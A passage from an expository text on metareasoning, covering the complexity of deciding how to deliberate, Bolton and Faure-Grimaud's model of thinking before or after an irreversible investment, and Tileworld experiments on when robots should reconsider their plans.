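This preserves a way of modelling limited agents, but it doesn't much help someone wondering at one o'clock whether to keep thinking. The proof doesn't construct the set, and it takes the agent's impressions of its options as given, even if they are mistaken. Lipman points out that these impressions can depend on trivial features of the presentation. An agent with a list of 45,000 strategies would probably notice that the first is worse than the second, but might miss this if the better one were in row 20,000. Also, no procedure in the set can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

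### How hard it is to deliberate optimally

Even an agent with accurate impressions may be unable to work out the best way to deliberate. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* studies three problems, each with a fixed limit on deliberation, that most metareasoning systems have to solve in some form. It classifies them by computational complexity, or how the work required grows with the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. An NP-hard problem, such as exact calculation in Protos's belief networks, is at least as hard as everything in NP, and an NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem that is in NP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe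 that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

| Problem | What the agent has to decide | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Performance profiles | How to divide computing time among several anytime algorithms whose progress it can predict perfectly | NP-complete |
| Action evaluation | Which possible action to evaluate first, without enough time to evaluate them all | NP-hard |
| State disambiguation | Which questions to ask, and in what order, to find out what situation it is in | NP-hard if each situation allows only one answer to each question; PSPACE-hard in general |

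The example for the first problem is a newspaper company that has from midnight until five to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It can save at most 2.5, by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4. One extra hour changes the whole plan, so the company can't find the best plan by extending a shorter one. The difficulty comes from algorithms that make no progress for a while and then improve. If returns diminish throughout, as Horvitz and Breese assumed, the problem is easy. Conitzer and Sandholm doubt that returns usually follow this pattern, since many algorithms need time to set up, and some start improving again after switching to a different search technique. But this hardness result is the weakest of the three. If the number of time steps is moderate, a computer can still find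 the best division of time quickly by building a table of the best savings for each number of cities and hours.

In an example of the action evaluation problem, a robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1, and digging where there is no metal is worth 0. Site A has a 1 in 8 chance of gold, worth 5. Site B has an even chance of silver, worth 3, and site C has an even chance of copper, worth 2. The robot has five units of time for tests, which take three units at B and two each at A and C. It should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. This plan has an expected value of about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at B without any tests. With three sites, one can compare all the plans, but Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, even if every action has at most one test with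 two possible results and all values are −1, 0 or 1.

The third problem is the hardest. A robot comes to a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0, but the wrong move destroys the robot. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because a "yes" means the gap is a staircase, and no other single result can identify the gap. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something and listening for it to land, because the result determines which test to run next. Starting with this test is worth 5/12, while starting with either of the others is worth at most 1/3. A rule that looks only one calculation ahead would start with the wrong test, as it can in chess.

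These are worst-case results, so there may still be methods that are fast on most problems or come close to the optimum. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend the results as an argument against metareasoning. They also leave open how hard the problem is when an agent can always keep deliberating but loses something by doing so, which is closer to the situation of the doctor and the person planning her evening.

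### Stopping without the best rule

When the best way to deliberate is too hard to find, an agent can act on its best guess, as the agent in Lipman's model does when it has to choose without computing. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin asks what makes it rational to stop moving to higher-order questions, such as whether one has worked out enough alternatives. He answers that an agent may stop when further deliberation about how to deliberate is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available acts. This justifies stopping without a proof that it is optimal, but it doesn't improve the guess. Someone who wrongly believes that she never has good ideas in the afternoon will still settle for a bad plan at one o'clock.

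The political theorist Jon Elster proposed ending the regress by satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. The best rule in the evening example is a satisficing rule, to accept the first plan worth at least 80. But that threshold depends on how much effort thinking takes. If each half-hour took effort worth 8 instead of 2, the threshold would be 60. Thorstad objects to Elster's proposal because a satisficer has to set a threshold and choose the order in which to look at options, and can deliberate about both.

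A rule learned or designed beforehand avoids this work at the moment of choice. Examples include Hansen and Zilberstein's table of when to stop and Labiosa and Hanna's learned controller. If engineers spend 500 hours on such a rule and an agent uses it for 100,000 decisions, the design work comes to 18 seconds per decision. The engineers still have to decide when the rule is good enough, but they do so once instead of 100,000 times. The rule may be useless for a decision unlike the earlier ones, and most people choose a career too rarely to learn a rule for when to stop thinking about it.

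People seem to have learnt such rules too. According to research that Thorstad cites, they control their thinking largely by feelings that arise as they think, which takes much less effort than reasoning about their own reasoning. These rules allow some mistakes. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Someone who checked every quick answer would catch this mistake, but would also waste effort checking the ones that were right.

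Thorstad therefore evaluates the act, the deliberation that led to it, and the control of that deliberation separately. The answer "10 cents" is wrong and the reasoning behind it is poor, but the decision not to check may still have been reasonable. He thinks people probably face only the first few levels of the regress, because they can't deliberately control anything higher. He also thinks each level is an ordinary decision problem that can be solved without first solving the ones above it. This removes the threat of an endless regress, but it doesn't explain how an agent should find a good answer at the levels it does face.

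## An irreversible investment: deliberating before or after committing

An entrepreneur can build a factory at a cost of I. One period after she builds it, either market A or market B will open, with equal probability, and she will then choose what to make. A standard product earns 6 in either market. A new product earns 10 with probability 0.7 and nothing with probability 0.3, independently in each market. She already has the facts to tell whether the new product would succeed, but working it out takes time. She can do this before or after she builds.

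The story illustrates a model from a 2005 working paper by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, which *The Review of Economic Studies* published in 2009. They described it as a model of "bounded rationality" in the working paper and of "costly decision making" in the published abstract. The newer label fits better, since the entrepreneur's only limitation is that her thinking takes time.

### What slow thinking does to a payoff

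In each period the entrepreneur can think about the new product's prospects in one market. With probability λ she finds the answer, and can then act or turn to the other market in the same period. Otherwise the period ends and she has learned nothing. She discounts payoffs by a factor of δ for each period of delay.

Let L be the factor by which this thinking reduces the value of whatever has to wait for it. With probability λ she loses nothing. With probability 1 − λ she faces the same situation one period later, so L = λ + (1 − λ)δL, which gives

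L = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, L is about 0.909. Thinking through each market delays her by one period on average, and anything she postpones to do so loses about 9% of its value.

The new product returns H = 10 with probability p = 0.7 and nothing otherwise, while the standard product returns S = 6. If she has to choose without thinking, she should make the new product, which is worth G = pH = 7 on average. If she knows whether the new product will succeed, she makes it when it will and makes the standard one when it won't, which is worth B = pH + (1 − p)S = 8.8 on average.

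The model requires that I < δS = 5.4. The factory then earns more than it costs even if she only ever makes the standard product, so she should build it whatever she learns by thinking.

### Four strategies

If she builds at once and guesses, she gets

−I + δG = 6.3 − I

If she builds at once and thinks when she sees which market has opened, only the returns have to wait for her thinking:

−I + δLB = 7.2 − I

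She can also plan completely, thinking through both markets before she builds. This holds up the whole project twice, but once the market opens she can act without delay:

L²(δB − I) = 0.826 × (7.92 − I)

The last strategy is to go step by step. She thinks about market A first. If the new product would succeed there, she builds, and thinks about B only if B opens. If it would fail, she thinks about B as well before building. This is worth

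L[ p(−I + δH/2 + δLB/2) + (1 − p)L(−I + δS/2 + δB/2) ]

| Cost of the factory | Build, then guess | Build, then think | Step by step | Complete plan | Any of the last three, if thinking were instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.30 | 4.20 | 4.15 | 4.07 | 4.92 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 3.20 | 3.27 | 3.24 | 3.92 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 2.20 | 2.38 | 2.41 | 2.92 |

Building first and thinking afterwards is best if the factory costs up to about 3.41. The step-by-step strategy is best from there to 4.5, and complete planning is best from 4.5 to the limit of 5.4. In general, the lower boundary is δL(B − pH/2) / (1 + L − pL), and the upper one is δH/2.

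Subtracting the payoff of building first from the payoffs of the two planning strategies shows where the differences come from:

Complete plan: (1 − L) · [ (1 + L)I − δLB ]

Step by step: (1 − L) · [ (1 + L)I − δLB + pL(δH/2 − I) ]

At I = 4, the brackets are about 0.44 and 0.75. Multiplying them by 1 − L, which is about 0.09, gives advantages of 0.04 and 0.07 over building first.

When thinking is instant, L = 1. Both differences contain the factor 1 − L, so they are zero, and all three strategies are worth 3.92 at I = 4. This is Rubinstein's equivalence between early and late choice. The equivalence fails when thinking is slower, even though the entrepreneur receives the same facts at the same dates, nobody reacts to her plans, and all three strategies lead to the same final choice of product in each market.

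L is also 1 if δ is 1, however slowly she thinks, because she then loses nothing by waiting. So the timing of her thinking matters only if thinking takes time and delay reduces her payoff. The gain from choosing when to think is modest here. At I = 4, thinking adds 0.90 to the payoff of building first, and choosing the best time to think adds another 0.07. At I = 5, choosing the best time adds 0.21, nearly a tenth of the payoff of building first.

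### Why delay pays without option value

Option value can't explain the delay, because this investment never turns out badly. Waiting also brings no news, because neither market opens until a period after the entrepreneur builds. If she sat idle for a period and then built and thought as before, her payoff would fall from 3.20 to 2.88.

Delay can be worthwhile because a period of thinking loses her less value before she builds than after. Before she builds, it postpones both the cost and the returns, so she loses a tenth of the project's net value. With instant thinking that value is 3.92 at I = 4, and a tenth of it is about 0.39. Once she has paid for the factory, a period of thinking postpones only the returns. Their present value is 7.92, so she loses about 0.79, twice as much.

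But planning for both markets takes two lost periods on average instead of one, because she also thinks about the market that will not open. At I = 4, the payoffs are close because she loses twice as many periods, but each reduces her payoff by about half as much. The more the factory costs, the smaller its net value is compared with its returns, and the more attractive planning becomes.

Unlike an ideal agent, the entrepreneur can't choose when to plan separately from when to invest, because each period she spends planning delays the building work. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud describe the trade-off as deciding more slowly now in order to react more quickly to later events.

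The same reasoning can lead someone to deliberate before investing even though she would guess rather than deliberate afterwards. Suppose I = 5 and λ is only 0.26. Working out the answer after building takes so long that guessing is better: building first is worth 1.30 if she guesses and 1.17 if she deliberates. But planning for both markets before building is worth 1.77. She therefore deliberates for several periods even though she was always going to build the factory, which might well look like confusion to an observer.

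### Satisficing

Suppose she has thought about market A and knows that the best product there will earn π, which is either 10 or 6. If she builds now, she may still have to think about B later. If she thinks about B now, she holds up the factory. The gain from continuing before she builds is

L(−I + δπ/2 + δB/2) − (−I + δπ/2 + δLB/2) = (1 − L)(I − δπ/2)

The returns from market B don't affect the choice, because she can't earn them until she has thought about B, whether she builds before or after doing so. If she deliberates first, she pays for the factory later but also receives A's returns later. So she should keep deliberating if the factory costs more than the expected present value of the returns she has already planned for, and build if it costs less.

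At I = 4, a successful new product in A is worth 0.9 × 10/2 = 4.5, so she builds. Stopping at that point gives her 4.10, compared with 4.05 for continuing. After a failure, she has the standard product in A, worth 2.7, and goes on to think about B, because continuing gives her 2.42 and stopping gives her 2.30.

This is what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. As with the plans for an evening, the costs and returns determine what counts as good enough, so she doesn't have to pick a standard arbitrarily. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud prove that it is never optimal to stop thinking ahead after bad news but continue after good news, because delay costs more after good news.

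With more markets, she stops considering them once she has found enough good news. Suppose there are three equally likely markets and the factory costs 5. She builds immediately if the new product would succeed in the first market she considers. Otherwise, she works through all three, even if the product would succeed in the second. This strategy is worth 2.25, slightly more than the 2.20 from building first.

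When the states are equally likely and have the same possible returns, settling just one question before committing, so as to be partly prepared, is a mistake if she already knows that she will build whatever the answer is. At I = 2, for instance, she would build even after bad news about A, because the returns would still be worth 2.7, enough to cover the cost. Thinking about A first and then building is worth 5.05, while building straight away is worth 5.20.

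### When to leave the thinking until later

A faster thinker builds before deliberating in more cases. The highest cost at which building first is best rises from about 3.06 at λ = 0.28 to 3.41 at λ = 0.5, and approaches 3.67 as λ approaches 1. (Below 0.28, the entrepreneur does better to guess than to think after building.) At I = 3.5, she should start with market A if λ is 0.5 but build at once if λ is above about 0.61. A fast thinker prefers to start the project sooner because her money is tied up only briefly while she works out what to do, so committing without a plan isn't necessarily careless.

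If a factory costs more than 3.67, even the fastest thinker should plan ahead, as long as her thinking takes some time. But the advantage of planning ahead shrinks as her thinking gets faster. At λ = 0.9 and I = 4, the step-by-step strategy beats building first by only 0.005.

Greater impatience can make it worthwhile to think before building a less expensive factory. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the lowest factory cost at which thinking first is worthwhile falls from about 3.41 to 2.83. Impatience gives a person a reason to build sooner, but it also makes her dislike paying now for later returns, and thinking first shortens the time between paying and earning the returns. If she is impatient enough, thinking is not worth the delay at any stage.

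The number of possible situations has a much larger effect. In the next table, the factory's cost stays at 4 while the number of equally likely markets increases. Only one of these markets will open.

| Number of markets | Build, then think | Complete plan | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 3.56 | Complete plan |
| 2 | 3.20 | 3.24 | Step by step (3.27) |
| 3 | 3.20 | 2.95 | Build, then think |
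| 10 | 3.20 | 1.51 | Build, then think |

A complete planner has to consider every possible market, and each one multiplies her payoff by 0.909, whereas someone who thinks after building has to consider only one. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud prove that building immediately is best if the number of markets is at least δS / (δS − I). At I = 4 this is 3.86, so their result covers four or more markets. Three are already enough in this example, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

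They offer this rule as one way out of the regress of deciding how to decide. It is easy to apply because it needs only the cost, the safe return and the discount factor, but the model leaves out the work the entrepreneur would have to do to find or prove it.

### What to think about first

When thinking ahead is worthwhile, the order in which the agent considers problems matters. The economists Roy Radner and Michael Rothschild had described managers under extreme pressure who do nothing but "put out fires". Bolton and Faure-Grimaud derive a milder version of this behaviour, in which the agent starts with the most likely, urgent or profitable situations and the easiest questions.

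Suppose market A opens with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the factory costs 4. The entrepreneur should then think about A first and build regardless of what she finds. This partial plan is worth 3.43. A complete plan is still worth 3.24 and building first is still worth 3.20, so the greater certainty raises only the value of partial planning.

Starting with an easy question lets her build sooner, but only if the answer is good enough for her to stop there. If she ends up answering both questions before she builds, the order makes no difference to the total time.

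Similarity between situations also favours partial planning, even though such planning leads to some mistakes. Suppose that a new product has a 70% chance of succeeding in each market, and that one that would succeed in A has a 97% chance of succeeding in B too. After thinking about A, she does best to build and make the same choice in B if it opens. This is worth 3.48, although she picks the wrong product about 2% of the time and would seem overconfident to an observer who counted mistakes. Building first and thinking later never leads to a wrong choice but is worth only 3.20.

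### Evidence and extensions

No experiment seems to have tested these thresholds directly. The nearest evidence is for the more general idea that people plan some things now and leave others until later. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, give the example of someone packing for a flight who knows she will take a car to the airport but hasn't yet thought about how to get from security to the gate. In their model, a person chooses how precisely to plan each future step by weighing the benefit of a better route against the amount of information the plan requires, and expects to plan again later.

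To test it, they showed 50 people 50 computer mazes and measured the time before the first move. People took longer in mazes where the model called for more planning at the start. The prediction explained about 12% of the variation in average response times between mazes, compared with 0.3% for the number of squares that a standard search algorithm considers. The pattern is real but weak, and it is little evidence about investment because the players had no large outlay to postpone.

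*Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2018) models agents who prepare for many contingencies but can process only a limited amount of information. They divide their attention so that the expected loss from a poor choice, multiplied by the probability of the contingency, is the same for every contingency. So if a crisis is a thousand times less likely than normal conditions, the expected loss when it comes is a thousand times larger. Each agent's neglect may be sensible given its limits, but limited liability makes agents prepare even less and creates inefficiencies. An earlier version, *Inattention to Rare Events*, adds that agents are least prepared when the right action in the rare event is unrelated to the right action in normal times. This matches the entrepreneur's case, where an answer about A is a useful guide to B only if the markets are alike.

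Bolton and Faure-Grimaud originally wanted a theory of contracts. The economist Oliver Hart had said that many contracts have gaps because the parties can't think very carefully about the consequences of what they agree to. Bolton (2009), in *Satisficing Contracts*, summarises the resulting model, in which thinking through what to do in each possible state takes effort for both partners in a venture. Their contract sets out a first plan of action and a division of the proceeds, and may leave the rest open. The partners choose to leave these gaps for the same reason that the entrepreneur builds before she has thought about market B.

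In an example from *On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021), an agent divides the time before a fixed deadline between thinking and doing. It starts by thinking only if the deadline is far enough away, because successful thinking is then worth more than successful doing. In a timed game such as chess, thinking before a move has another drawback that the entrepreneur doesn't face, because the opponent can also use the time to prepare (*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, 2026).

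### Limits of the model

The advantage of planning ahead depends on the assumption that the entrepreneur thinks equally fast before and after she knows which market has opened. That assumption is doubtful. *Failures of Contingent Thinking* (2020) describes an empirical consensus that people reason better about contingencies when they face less uncertainty. At I = 4, she would do better to build first if seeing the market open raised λ only slightly, from 0.50 to just above 0.54.

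In the model, she also cannot think while she builds. Real factories take a long time to build, and their owners can use that time to think. If she could make one attempt at market A's question during construction, or at B's if she had already settled A's, then at I = 4 building first would be worth 3.38 and the best strategy of thinking ahead would be worth 3.40, so the advantage of thinking ahead would shrink from 0.07 to 0.02.

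The working paper's list of optimal strategies is incomplete for slow thinkers. If the factory costs more than δH/2, the list gives a slow thinker only two options, making a complete plan or not thinking. With λ = 0.2 and I = 5, the complete plan is worth 1.49 and not thinking is worth 1.30. But she could also think about A, build if the news is good, and guess if B opens. If the news about A is bad, she would think about B before building. This strategy is worth 1.58. The omission doesn't affect the comparisons at λ = 0.5, where thinking after the market opens is better than guessing.

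The model also deliberately assumes that the project looks profitable at first and that the entrepreneur has only one project to consider. If the project looked unprofitable at first, she would lose nothing by delaying it, and Bolton and Faure-Grimaud expect her to think until it looked worthwhile or she had learnt everything relevant. Their analysis would then apply as before. Allowing several irreversible projects would change more. The theorem that she never stops thinking on bad news depends on her having only one project, because with several, bad news could be a reason to stop thinking about one and invest in another.

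Finally, deliberating in advance helps only if the answers stay true. If the new product's prospects in each market changed at random every period, whatever the entrepreneur worked out before building would be out of date by the time a market opened, so she should do all of her thinking then.

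## A robot in a changing world: when to reconsider a plan

A delivery robot has planned a route to a parcel on the far side of an office building. On its way, it detects a second parcel close behind it. It can carry on, or stop and work out whether to change the plan. If it stops, someone may collect either parcel while it is computing.

Schut and Wooldridge call an environment static if it can't change while an agent deliberates, and dynamic if it can. The number in the prime bet was static. The patient in intensive care did change, but a single curve could describe the harm from waiting. In the robot's building, options appear and disappear one at a time, and some may be gone before the robot has finished evaluating them. Schut and Wooldridge mention a similar problem with MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. If identifying an infection took 48 hours, MYCIN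 couldn't reach a decision before then, although a doctor often has to act on earlier evidence.

A plan can also be out of date by the time it is ready. Suppose it depends on ten facts, each with a 1% chance of changing each second. After seven seconds of calculation, the chance that all ten still hold is only about one half. A slower, more thorough calculation may therefore produce an excellent plan for a situation that no longer exists. But unlike the entrepreneur, who couldn't think while she was building, the robot can plan while it moves, so thinking doesn't always delay action.

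### Why limited agents need plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an account of what plans do for agents that can't think about everything at once. Bratman (1992) gives the example of his intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday. He treats this intention as a distinct state of mind, whereas one philosophical tradition tries to explain it as a combination of desires and beliefs. Someone can want to fly home on Sunday and also want to go to a concert that evening. Once she intends to fly, she stops considering the concert and starts working out how to get to the airport.

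Plans save thought because they settle questions. Suppose a traveller has five things to decide and ten options for each, which makes 100,000 combinations. If she treats three of the five as settled, only 100 combinations remain. An ideal agent could effortlessly compare all 100,000 again at every moment, so it would gain nothing by treating a question as settled.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. A filter removes options that conflict with the agent's current plan before the agent compares them in detail. Because circumstances change, an override lets a conflicting option through if it looks important enough. The agent then adds that option to the list it will deliberate about, but doesn't yet change its plan.

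The override has to use less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. It will therefore make mistakes, letting through some options that the agent then rejects and blocking others that the agent would have chosen.

### Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, described a simulated world for testing such designs. A robot moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Objects appear and disappear while it works. The experimenter controls how fast the world changes and how the robot decides when to reason. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way to control reasoning depends largely on the environment.

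Their override compares only the points that two holes offer. The robot reconsiders if a new hole is worth more than its current target by at least a set margin. When it deliberates, it can also take distance into account, by dividing a hole's points by

(distance from robot to hole) + 2 × (sum of the distances from the hole to the tiles needed)

Suppose the robot is heading for a hole worth 60 points, each hole needs one tile, and the margin is 20.

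| Hole | Points | Distance from robot | Distance from tile | Value after deliberation | Does the robot reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 60 | 4 | 3 | 6 | – |
| Distant hole | 90 | 20 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Nearby hole | 50 | 1 | 2 | 10 | No |

The robot gains nothing by stopping to deliberate about the distant hole. The nearby hole is the best of the three, but the robot ignores it because it offers fewer points. The robot would consider it only if the designer set the margin below −10, and then it would also stop for many holes that aren't worth considering.

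In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that an agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered and how fast its world changed, and that commitment to a plan could be effective.

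In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complex Tileworld, where the robot had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of a hole. These additions gave it more to deliberate about. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination, or 7,854 runs in all. The least committed robot always stopped to consider the changes it detected, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before completing its plan.

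More committed robots tended to score higher. The table compares the most and least committed robots at nine of the 11 rates of change. The t-statistic measures the most committed robot's lead relative to random variation, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-statistic | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

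The most committed robot had a modest lead over the least committed one, at most about 0.11 on Pollack's normalised scale of effectiveness. The lead grew and then shrank as the rate of change increased, but the least committed robot never overtook the most committed one. Pollack also found that, beyond a certain point, making a robot more or less committed had no effect.

She explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the robot has plenty of time to consider them, so a filter saves little. As the world speeds up, unnecessary deliberation does more harm. But the robot also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so missing a good one matters more, which reduces the advantage of ignoring new options. At the highest rate of change, both robots failed at almost everything, so their results hardly differed.

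### When caution wins

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), did find conditions in which the cautious agent was better. In their simpler version of Tileworld, a robot scores by reaching holes on a 20 × 20 grid. Making a plan takes 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps, depending on the experiment. They measured effectiveness as the robot's score divided by the highest possible score.

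When planning took no time, the bold robot did better in slow worlds, but the cautious one overtook it at a rate of change of about 28, meaning that the world's clock ticked about 28 times for each move a robot made. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 ticks, or about 9 to 34 moves at that rate. Two random squares on the grid are about nine moves apart on average, so a hole could easily vanish before a robot reached it.

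The bold robot sometimes led even when planning took no time. This is surprising, because an ideal agent would then lose nothing by reconsidering. A possible reason is that the robots always chose the nearest hole, without considering how soon holes might vanish. Suppose a cautious robot is five moves from an old hole when a new one appears four moves behind it. The robot turns back, and the old hole may be gone by the time it returns, whereas the bold robot would probably have reached both.

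If planning takes time, constant reconsideration soon becomes very wasteful. A cautious robot replans after every move. If each plan takes four time steps, it needs 50 steps to reach a hole ten moves away, while a bold robot, which plans only once, needs 14. In the experiments, the cautious robot's performance fell the most as planning time increased.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that controls a robot and writes out its reasoning before each action. If each round of reasoning takes 20 seconds and each action takes one, the whole sequence takes 210 seconds for ten actions. If the model reasons once and then carries out all ten actions, the whole sequence takes 30 seconds, but the model can't respond to anything that happens in the meantime.

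### Choosing when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge's own proposal was an adaptive robot that decides at each step whether to reconsider. They adapted Russell and Wefald's rule from game-playing, so the robot compares the estimated value of deliberating with that of the next move in its current plan. Ideally, the robot would deliberate exactly when doing so would change its plan. It can't know this beforehand, so it uses an estimate. Let d be its distance from the hole it is heading for, D the average distance from its position to every square on the grid, and n the number of new holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps going if

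d < D / n

and otherwise reconsiders. For example, if the average distance is 9 and the robot expects three new holes, it continues only if its target is less than three moves away. The robot doesn't need to look for the new holes to apply this test. It only needs to know how often they tend to appear.

When planning took no time, the adaptive robot was more effective than both the bold and the cautious robot at every rate of change. As planning time increased, its lead over the bold robot almost disappeared, but the adaptive robot still made far fewer moves, presumably because it made fewer trips to holes that had already vanished. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that the adaptive robot was still better overall, which is reasonable if moving uses fuel or causes wear, but the two were about equal if only the score matters.

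The rule is rather rough. With four new holes, it puts the nearest one at a quarter of the average distance, but for holes scattered at random over a square grid, about 60% is more realistic. The robot therefore tends to overestimate what it would gain by reconsidering. Schut and Wooldridge's general formula subtracts the loss from the time that deliberation takes, but their Tileworld rule does not. This omission affects how to interpret their finding that the adaptive robot became less committed as planning took longer. They explain that more can change during a longer planning period, so the robot needs to replan sooner. That is true, but longer planning also increases the time lost to each reconsideration, which the rule leaves out.

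The designers also told the robot how often holes would appear, and this rate stayed the same. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have to estimate the rate, and it would keep following old plans if its estimate was too low or keep stopping to replan if it was too high. Schut and Wooldridge suggested that the robot could learn the rate by trial and error, much as Labiosa and Hanna's controller later learned when to plan.

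### Planning before and during a journey

An agent that keeps replanning doesn't need a complete plan before it starts. Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making*, distinguish two kinds of planning. In precursor deliberation, an agent has one chance to produce a policy and must then follow it. In recurrent deliberation, it replans as it goes, using what it observes.

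Their experiments, from the early 1990s, simulated a robot on one floor of a university building. The robot could be in 166 locations and face in four directions, giving 664 possible states. Turning or moving forward succeeded only 80% of the time, and the robot could get stuck in some places, such as stairwells. Every action in a fixed list of ten would therefore succeed only about 11% of the time, so the robot needed a policy that also covered what to do when an action failed.

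Working out the best policy for all 664 states takes a lot of computation, so Dean and colleagues' program starts with a small set of states called the envelope. The envelope might contain only the states along one route to the goal. The program finds a good policy for those states and relies on simple default reactions everywhere else. If it has more time, it adds states that the robot is likely to stray into and improves the policy. The main calculation takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of states, so each round on an envelope of 66 states needs roughly a thousandth of the work for the whole floor.

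The program still has to divide its time between enlarging the envelope and improving the policy for the states already in it. Dean and colleagues collected 380,000 data points on how much the policy improved as the envelope grew. In each round, their program added the number of states expected to improve the policy most per unit of computing time. A robot that plans only before it sets off must also decide when to stop planning. It can use the doctor's halting-time condition if the loss from delay grows at a constant rate.

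A robot that replans as it moves can postpone more of its planning. In one version of recurrent deliberation, it computes a new policy only when it leaves the envelope, the set of states its current policy covers. In another, it replans at regular intervals and concentrates on the states it is likely to reach soon, so it can ignore an unlikely mishap at the far end of the building until it gets close.

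Dean and colleagues also describe a robot that plans and moves at the same time. One part of the program carries out the current policy while another works on the next. The two communicate only every n ticks, when the planner sends its latest policy and receives the robot's current state. If n is 10, the planner starts from the robot's state at tick 10 and delivers its policy at tick 20, so it has to plan for wherever the robot might be by then. Suppose the robot is moving down a corridor and stays where it is when a move fails. The most likely result of ten attempted moves is an advance of eight squares, which has a probability of only 30%. If n is 2, the robot advances exactly two squares 64% of the time, but the planner has only a fifth as long to compute. A longer interval allows more thorough planning, but the planner then has to prepare for more possible positions.

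### Options that expire

An agent also has to decide which option to plan for first when some will soon be unavailable. In 2019, Shperberg and colleagues studied how to divide planning effort among actions that expire.

Suppose a robot needs to send a parcel by bus or tram and has only an outline of each route. The bus plan takes three minutes to complete and has a 60% chance of being workable. The bus leaves in four minutes. The tram plan takes five minutes to complete and has an 80% chance of being workable, independently of the bus plan. The tram leaves in nine minutes.

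If the robot starts with the more promising option, the tram, it finishes that plan after five minutes, when the bus has already left, so its chance of sending the parcel is 80%. If it starts with the bus, it finishes after three minutes and still has time to plan for the tram if the bus plan fails, so its chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92%. Switching between the two plans every minute gives only 80%, because the robot would not finish the bus plan until the fifth minute.

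Starting with the most urgent option isn't always right either. If the tram leaves after seven minutes, the robot has time to complete only one of the plans. It should ignore the bus and plan for the tram, which gives it an 80% chance instead of 60%.

With more options, the robot has to choose a set of plans that it can complete before their deadlines. If plan i works with probability pᵢ and the plans succeed independently, the chance that at least one plan in the set works is

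1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means that the terms for all the plans in the set are multiplied together. For any given set, the robot should work through the plans in order of their deadlines, because if that order doesn't meet them all, no other order will. The difficult part is choosing the set, because each minute spent on one option may be the minute in which another expires.

### Committing to a first step

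Planning during execution also makes it possible to start before the plan is complete. Suppose a robot is at a junction and needs four more minutes of computing to find out whether to go left or right. It currently thinks that left is the better route with probability q. If it waits, it loses four minutes. If it sets off to the left while it computes and left is correct, it saves those four minutes. If left is wrong, it has to walk back for four minutes, so it starts on the correct route four minutes later than if it had waited. Setting off at once therefore saves

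4q − 4(1 − q) = 8q − 4

minutes on average, which is positive if q is above one half. At q = 0.7, the robot saves 1.6 minutes.

The answer changes if a door locks behind the robot and it can't turn back. Suppose going the wrong way makes the journey 20 minutes longer. The robot has avoided the four-minute wait, so it loses 16 minutes overall. Setting off early then saves time on average only if q is above 0.8, so at q = 0.7 the robot should wait.

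Committing early can also improve the planning, because the planner no longer has to consider the alternatives. Suppose the robot has four possible next moves, and its planner can examine 4,000 future positions before the current move ends. If the robot hasn't committed to a next move, the planner might examine 1,000 positions after each of the four. If it has, the planner can examine 4,000 positions after the chosen move, which is enough to look about one step further ahead when there are four options at every step.

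In 2022, Gu and colleagues studied when a planner should commit to an action while its search continues. The planner must divide its time between checking the next move and preparing for the moves after it. Suppose a robot's best next move looks worth 10 and its closest rival 9. Another second spent comparing them has a 10% chance of showing that the rival is really worth 14, and otherwise changes nothing, so the comparison is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If spending that second on what to do after the best move would improve the result by 0.7 on average, the robot should commit now. If the chance of a surprise is 20%, the comparison is worth 0.8, and the robot should keep the choice open for another second, provided its current move will last that long.

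## A predictor that reasons about the agent: why a policy may have to be chosen early

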